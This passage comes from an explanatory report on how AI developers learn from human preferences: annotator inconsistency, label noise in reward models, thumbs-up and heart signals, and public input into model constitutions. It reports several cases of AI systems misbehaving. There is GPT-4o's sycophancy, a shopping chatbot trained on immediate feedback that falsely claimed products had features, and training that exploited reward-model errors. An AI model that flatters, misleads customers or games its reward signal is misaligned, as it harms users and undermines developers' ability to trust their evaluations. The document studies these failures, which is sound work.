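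The participants had already clicked on a reply before the swap, and a normal annotation system would have recorded that click correctly, so the result doesn't mean that 91 percent of annotators' choices are arbitrary. The researchers who studied changing answers about kidney patients concluded that developers should ask people for their reasons. The experiment weakens that proposed safeguard, because people can give sensible reasons for a choice they didn't make.

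Wu also tested 15 AI judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. After each judge had chosen a reply and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. The judges could still read their earlier answers, which made the task easier for them than for people. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

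Disagreement swayed the judges far more. When Wu correctly stated the judges' choice but said that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical judge switched 91 percent of the time. A developer who replaces human annotators with AI judges would therefore also have to keep hints about the preferred answer out of the instructions.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

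Wu next tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model. Wu took 160,800 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and randomly swapped the winner and loser in 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of them, then trained two small language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the results.

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the human's chosen reply a higher score. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33 percent.

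Randomly swapping labels brings the expected vote on each pair closer to 50–50. As long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped, this shrinks the score gap but doesn't change the expected winner. Accuracy depends only on which option wins, so stable accuracy is partly good news.

Swapping 10 percent of the labels changed the smaller model's choice of winner in 11 percent of the test pairs, but accuracy barely moved because the new mistakes and the new correct answers nearly cancelled out. The models trained on noisier labels also relied more on the length of a reply, a simple cue that survives when subtler ones get lost, so random errors in the data can produce a systematic bias in the model.

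Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to a prompt, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random reply, and at 50 percent they were no better than random. Yet each reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. A developer who checked accuracy would have noticed the problem at 50 percent, where accuracy fell to the level of chance, but would have had little warning before that.

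It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs closest in quality nearly eliminated the score gap, while swapping them on the 30 percent furthest apart left it largely intact. The experiment shows a worst case, because Wu reversed every close pair. Annotators waver most on close pairs but would still get some right.

### Annotators under strain

Swapping labels in an experiment doesn't bias the data toward any particular kind of reply, but annotators' working conditions might. Some annotators spend hours reading about abuse, violence and suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under such strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their answers could shift in the same direction.

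Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. If strain affects 20 percent of judgments and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply in those judgments, that reply's overall share rises by 3 points. A rise from 50 to 53 percent, for example, would give it an advantage of 0.12 in the reward model's scores.

RLHF can magnify such a small advantage, depending on how strongly it penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, a score advantage multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(advantage / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the comforting reply's odds by 3.3. Developers might miss this in the usual accuracy test, because they often test a reward model on judgments from the same group of annotators.

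There is a plan to test this hypothesis, but there are no results yet. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate online content or label harmful material, not from those who compare chatbot replies. The most direct prediction is that the longer annotators work with distressing content, the more strongly they prefer comforting replies. Testing this would require the companies' private records.

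Outsiders could look for the predicted pattern in finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose giving models 200 prompts about loss, loneliness, possible self-harm and neutral topics, then measuring how soon and how strongly the replies comfort the user. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, and would test only whether these measures work. Even a clear pattern could have other causes, such as a company's decision to make its chatbot warm.

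### When errors cancel out

Developers can fairly respond to much of this evidence that no single annotation has to be reliable, because a reward model learns from many thousands of them and random errors in opposite directions cancel out. But a bias that pushes many annotators the same way remains however many annotations are collected.

In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of annotators would, on reflection, prefer a short reply A to a grieving user over a long reply B. In one version of the task, everyone clicks the wrong reply 20 percent of the time. In another, the instructions praise thorough answers, which leads a quarter of the annotators who prefer A to choose B, while none who prefer B switch to A.

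| | Expected share for A | Score gap | Chance that A wins 100 votes | Chance that A wins 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | +0.41 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Random errors | 56% | +0.24 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Shared bias | 45% | −0.20 | 13% | Under 0.1% |

Random errors shrink the score gap, but A stays ahead, and more votes make that result more certain. The biased instructions lead to the wrong result, so A can win only by luck, which becomes less likely as votes are added.

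Both patterns appear in PluriHarms. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22 percent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49. For the two reactor requests, 24 percent of annotators gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Simply counting the inconsistent annotators would not have shown that their contradictions cancelled out for the app but not for the reactor.

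To test what a model learns from such data, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and had them talk to four language models without knowing which was which. Although the annotators had been inconsistent, they preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings to the same model without that training. They liked the trained model's first reply best 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the other.

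However, the models trained on PRISM ratings also wrote longer replies and flattered people more, and participants preferred both. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared. Averaging preserved whatever most annotators favoured, including things that may not be good for them. The test also used judgments much like those in the training data, which may have favoured the trained models, as in the experiment with ratings and comparisons.

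Developers could also try to model a shared bias and subtract it, an approach that Ghafouri and colleagues welcome. This requires data in which the format varies. If A appears on the left for half the annotators and on the right for the rest, the choices of people who always click left cancel out, and the developer can estimate how many such people there are. Similarly, the developer could give different instructions to different annotators and compare the results.

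If everyone has read the same instructions, a 45 percent share for A could mean that 45 percent of people really prefer it, or that 60 percent do and the instructions misled some of them. No formula can distinguish the two from the votes alone. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* makes the related argument that when groups have conflicting values, a developer cannot learn what each group wants from pooled comparisons, however many it collects.

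Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the questions would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The repeats would expose people who answer at random, but they would miss a consistent bias, because the affected annotators would give the same answer both times. The developer has to ask the questions in a different way to find such a bias.

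## Clicks and thumbs-up as training data

Developers can also learn from people who aren't answering a researcher's question. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel may give the reply a thumbs-up, copy it, argue with it or leave. Social media companies rank posts by similar signals, such as likes, replies and viewing time, and treat these signals as revealed preferences. A thumbs-up is a borderline case because the user is stating an opinion, but nobody has told them what counts as a good reply or given them a second one to compare it with.

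### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user even against the facts or good judgment.

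By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, dated 2 May, it explained that it trains with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

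For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply comes out ahead by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a model that had learned to earn approval through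 flattery was likely to pass.

OpenAI called its explanation of the flattery an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It published no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Paid annotators can reward flattery too, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences in general.

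After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and planned an opt-in trial phase for users to give feedback. It kept thumbs data, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure this.

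### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to heart reactions. Users of Meta AI can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that they had trained on annotators' comparisons. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

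| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts even kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

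This is strong evidence that a behavioural signal can change both a trained model and what it does in real use. But hearts were negatively correlated with safety scores, since users rarely reward a refusal, even a justified one.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. But the average share is only 0.1 percent, so a 28 percent increase adds 0.028 percentage points, which at the same rate would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02 percent. Even this estimate assumes that giving hearts makes people stay, but satisfied users may simply do more of both.

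### What a reaction leaves out

A heart depends on whether a person likes a reply and on whether that person bothers to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats these as separate variables, of which the developer observes only the combined result. If people never react to replies they dislike, then

P(heart) = P(likes the reply) × P(reacts, if they like it)

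Suppose 60 percent of users who ask about a quarrel like a candid reply, and 1 percent of those add a heart. 40 percent like a flattering reply, but 3 percent of those add a heart because it delights them. Then 0.6 percent of all these users add a heart to the candid reply, and 1.2 percent add one to the flattering reply. A reward model trained to predict hearts would score the flattering reply higher, although fewer people liked it.

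Polite users can also mislead a developer. In an experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learned from simulated users, some of whom thanked it for trying and left without a solution. In three of five runs, the system counted one to three of these polite exits as successes on the first night and trained on them. The model's exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. In the other two runs, its scores reached 55 and 57, close to its average of 62 with a perfect judge of success. Real users may be less polite, but a developer who counts their thanks as approval faces the same risk.

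People can react only to what a system shows them, so if a chatbot never gives a candid reply, nobody can reward one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for assistants that decide when to offer help. Users reject bad suggestions, but when the assistant stays silent, it gets no sign of whether they needed help. Developers can partly fix this by sometimes showing options at random and recording how likely each one was to appear. Random selection is reasonable for film recommendations but harder to justify for advice to someone in distress.

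Even a frequent and unmistakable action may reflect impulse or habit more than values. A person may open every angry post about politics but still wish the feed had fewer of them.

### What people engage with and what they ask for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested for this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, to separate the algorithm's effect from people's own choice of accounts. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet,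 whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than the recent tweets by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a feed of recent tweets.

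Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person. They scored each "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

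With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. The feed that people's stated preferences seemed to support therefore depended considerably on the tie-breaking rule. The researchers never ran either feed on live users, and half of the tweets they could choose from came from the engagement algorithm, so a real feed based on stated preferences might behave differently.

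Some kinds of engagement fit people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. They compared each person's stated values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched less well (−0.15). A replication found the same for Democrats but a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

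The posts people liked or reposted correlated with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41). The posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had 27 times the weight of every other action, they would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues suggest this weighting as a possible cause of the mismatch and call for experiments to test it. Their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, so the exact correlations are somewhat uncertain.

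### Before and after the consequences

People usually press thumbs-up before they know whether the advice was any good. Training on this feedback can therefore reward a chatbot for making people expect too much from its advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it.

They tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer might need 8K resolution, and only the chatbot knows which of three televisions has it. The researchers trained one version on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the customer had made a decision and learned how it turned out. A language model played the customer and gave all the feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell, and the chatbot learned to claim that products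 had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two versions. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could return their purchases.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
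| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would think the two chatbots equally good. Human ratings of the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point once people knew the outcome, so timing affects human judgments as well as the AI judge's. However, the evidence that timing affects training comes only from AI verdicts.

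The shopping task is unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because a single fact settles whether the television meets the requirement. But someone who sends a harsh message and loses a friend may never learn whether a kinder one would have saved the friendship. Judging in hindsight can also penalize a sensible decision that had an unlucky result, much as judging outcomes did in the delivery game.

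Evidence from real conversations supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgments and decisions received a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

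Approval stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users expressed no regret. Collecting ratings later does not help if people never discover that they were misled. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply, so the pattern doesn't prove that they preferred the harmful element.

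Sharma and colleagues also used 360 artificial conversations, designed to tempt the chatbot into harmful replies, to test a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies changed the share of harmful ones little. The reward model didn't strongly favor harmful replies, as the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it also did little to reduce them.

A thumbs-up on a single reply can't record some harms because they appear outside the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments that found small but lasting effects on ordinary users' dealings with other people.

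### The case for learning from behaviour

Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use its chatbot. Users also ask about their own lives and have to live with the advice. The experiments with real money and electric shocks showed that people don't always do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case.

Behavioural data are also plentiful. Users gave only one heart per thousand messages, but Han and colleagues could still train on 100,000 hearts. A survey like the one on Twitter, by contrast, takes participants' time for every answer.

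The claim that behaviour is harder to fake holds best for actions that cost something, such as keeping a purchase. Clicking a heart is free, and Han and colleagues warn that some feedback is adversarial. Many people also adjust their clicks to steer recommendations. Smaller, less deliberate signals may be harder to control. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's mouse movements and gaze as they read chatbot replies. Reward models given only the text predicted people's preferences correctly about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Mouse and gaze data were more informative than many other clues, including which model wrote the reply.

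Users' follow-up messages can also be useful for training, though less reliably. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on follow-up messages such as requests for clarification. This improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

User behaviour can also expose a reward model's mistakes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chatbot built for social conversation. On prompts from user traffic, a reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high figure. But in a live test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9 percent. The developers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65 percent as a warning. The fall counted as a failure because the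 product's goal was engagement. For a chatbot that gives advice, a shorter conversation might mean the user got help sooner.

The same developers tried five user signals and kept two, the thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these two only to select training examples, and they describe direct reinforcement learning on such signals as an open problem.

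Companies can both watch what people do and ask them what they think. Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already combine engagement with surveys about individual posts, and that this can improve user retention. A chatbot developer could similarly ask a random sample of users a week later whether a reply had helped. In the example of the quarrel, suppose 90 percent of those who gave the candid reply a heart still approve of it, compared with 40 percent for the flattering one. Counting only the hearts from people who still approve gives 0.54 percent for the candid reply and 0.48 percent for the flattering one, which reverses their order. The correction would work only if the people who answered the follow-up resembled those who ignored it, and if a week was long enough to find out how the advice turned out.

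## Writing a constitution from public input

Asking users later whether a reply helped shows what they think of that reply, but not what rule they would want a chatbot to follow with everyone else. Developers who train a model on a constitution need such rules written down. Their staff can write them alone or consult the public first. Between 2023 and 2025, three teams consulted the public in different formats. One had people vote on short statements, another interviewed people about what matters in difficult conversations, and the third had people rank a chatbot's answers.

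### Voting on short statements

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, held the vote in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the 1,002 participants resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but all had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They voted on Polis, an online platform, where they could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and could then add their own statements for others to vote on. The request to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

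The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, because participants in a pilot without examples were often confused. Seven of the 21 drew on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

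Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the measure multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share in the other. Suppose the larger group has two-thirds of the participants. If 98 percent of that group and 60 percent of the smaller one support a statement, 85 percent agree overall, but the statement scores only 0.59 (0.98 × 0.60). A statement that 85 percent of each group supports has the same overall support but scores 0.72.

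*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The measure protects the smaller group, but not a minority spread across both groups. If one person in ten in each group strongly opposes a rule and everyone else agrees, the rule scores 0.81, which is higher than the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution (0.723).

Huang and colleagues based that cut-off on the length of the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, not on how much agreement a rule should have. They counted 95 separate ideas in that constitution and took statements from the top of the public's list until they had 95 as well. They reasoned that their training method, which they had not modified, was more likely to work on a text of similar length.

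The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them, because the training method needs instructions for choosing between two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which changes little. But a demand that the AI never control, rule or lead humans became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to" do so. This turned the ban participants had voted for into a preference, so if both responses are domineering, the model picks the milder one.

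About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues think their own opening statements made little difference to the result. But at least three of the public's principles, on cruelty, threatening behaviour and danger to humanity, came at least partly from opening statements based on Anthropic's constitution. Voters still had to approve these principles, but part of the overlap came from the researchers.

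Agreement was high, with opinion on the typical statement about as lopsided as a seven-to-one vote. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground, but the wording probably contributed, since few people will vote against respect or honesty. People also voted on one statement at a time, so they never had to say which principle should give way when two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also gave every principle the same weight, although people surely cared about some more than others.

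### Two models with different constitutions

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training). The two models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public constitution and 72.4 percent for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). Human raters found them about equally helpful.

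The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. The difference was barely statistically significant. The paper calls these scores harmlessness in its text but harmfulness in its table, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's concern with accessibility. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. A model that has learned to stay neutral might score well partly because it declines to guess.

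The same neutrality had an odd result on another test, which compares a model's answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers. The model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' opinions less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial AI, not one that shares their views, so a developer who tried to learn the public's values from opinion polls would have built a different model.

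When the question had a factual answer, the model with the public constitution was less reserved. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

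The experiment is good evidence that a different constitution can produce a different model, although some of the differences could be due to chance, since each constitution had only one training run. It is weaker evidence about the effect of format. Both models learned from lists of instructions in the same form, so the experiment tested the content of the principles and not how they were collected.

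### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that votes on short statements do not reveal values at all. Its examples from the Polis exercise include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Some of the comments resemble policies and others vague hopes, and two people who vote for the same comment may mean different things by it. Some of the vague wording came from the researchers who ran the exercise, since one of the quoted comments, about rectifying historical injustices, was among their 21 opening statements.

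Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and cares about for its own sake. A person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes about friendship.

The Moral Graph Elicitation method starts with a request to a chatbot, such as a parent asking how to handle disobedient children. A language model interviews each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. The interview produces a "values card" describing what matters to that person in that situation. Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for the situation. The researchers combine these judgments into a moral graph, in which each link records that people considered one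 value wiser than another in a given context.

A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. A participant might start from a slogan such as "pro-choice" or from the rule that the girl should follow her religious leader. The cards contain more practical criteria, such as whether the chatbot can encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda, or whether it can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

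The two slogans conflict, but a chatbot could satisfy both criteria in a single reply. People may agree more than their slogans suggest, or the overlap may come from the question, which is about how a chatbot should treat the girl, not whether abortion is right. People who think abortion is murder and people who think it is a woman's right can both approve of talking to a wise aunt, but they would disagree again if the girl asked for the address of a clinic.

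Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. They also report that values from people with relevant experience often rose to the top, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, though nobody had designated these women as experts in advance.

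The approval figures measure whether people liked the process, which matters if the aim is a constitution the public will accept. They are weaker evidence that the cards captured what people thought. In the experiment with secretly swapped chatbot replies, most participants didn't object when a page attributed the wrong choice to them, so some people might also accept a well-written card that isn't quite what they meant. The question about wisdom also encourages people to favour the more reflective-sounding card, and it makes sense only if values can be ranked. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the method is not well suited to situations that are basically power struggles, in which one side must lose.

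They did not train a model on the graph, so nobody knows whether it would produce a chatbot that behaves differently from one trained on a list of principles. Some evidence suggests that the principles' level of detail matters. According to *C3AI* (2025), Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, but specific principles were better for steering the finer points of behaviour.

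### Ranking answers, then editing the rules

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of principles. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Language models wrote the answers, most of which were meant to represent different opinions about what a good answer would be.

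OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It gave a reasoning model, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker, access to the Spec and had the model rank the same answers in the order the Spec seemed to require. Participants therefore didn't have to read the Spec. Their rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

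This doesn't mean that the public endorsed 80 percent of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could estimate how much by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec.

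The researchers turned disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The proposed rules could differ depending on who or what interpreted the responses. In one conversation, the researcher concluded that people would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

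OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy, existing product plans and risks that participants could not have seen. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the work, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text, which clarifies the old rule more than it changes it, allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition and adds that this applies to any politician, party or campaign.

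OpenAI declined one request that had considerable support and postponed another. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI already agreed with in principle but postponed until it had done more research and product work. Less than two months later, the company said it would allow erotica for adult users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Since OpenAI had already leaned that way, the survey may have had little to do with the decision.

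The format probably contributed to the disagreement over political content. A participant saw one user asking for one message, and a message written for its reader is usually more helpful than a generic one. The harm appears only when thousands of campaigns send millions of such messages. OpenAI notes that participants judged answers in isolation and did not weigh such trade-offs. If the company had instead asked participants to vote on "The AI should not help campaigns target individual voters", many of them might have agreed.

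### Rankings and reasons from the same people

The OpenAI study also used a second format, which allows a rare comparison between formats. After ranking the four answers to a request, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) combined the ratings into a score for each answer and checked whether the scores put the answers in the same order as the rankings.

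With all the criteria included, the scores matched the group's overall ranking on only 61 percent of pairs of answers, where chance would give 50 percent. The match was this weak even though people had ranked the answers and rated the criteria in the same session. Format may not be the only reason. Participants may have left out things they cared about, and Hitzig and colleagues say the method of adding up the ratings was only one of many possible.

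A follow-up study used 140 of the requests. Each of its 982 participants saw up to 20 of them and ranked three answers to each: the group's favourite from the first study and two rewritten versions of it. The scores now matched the group's ranking on 75 percent of pairs, and individual participants' preferences on a little over 60 percent. A language model had written one of the two new versions to satisfy more of the criteria, so the first study is better evidence of how far the two formats diverge when no answer has been written to fit the criteria.

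People rating criteria can also approve of two aims that are hard to satisfy together. In one request, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection to discrimination and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. A very tactful reply might do both. But someone ranking finished replies has to decide how much tact to give up for a clearer objection, while someone rating criteria can approve both without making that choice.

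Hitzig and colleagues next used language models, with human review, to reduce each list to at most four criteria that did not conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context, but the reduced list included neither demand. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay", the reduced list included both expressing no personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would say those criteria conflict, so this supposedly neutral editing can involve a moral judgment.

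### How much the public decides

OpenAI's drafters have so far treated public input as non-binding advice. In its 2025 report, OpenAI said that suggestions to change higher-level rules are less likely to succeed, and that it did not check its final proposals with participants. Earlier that year, it had mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader input in future.

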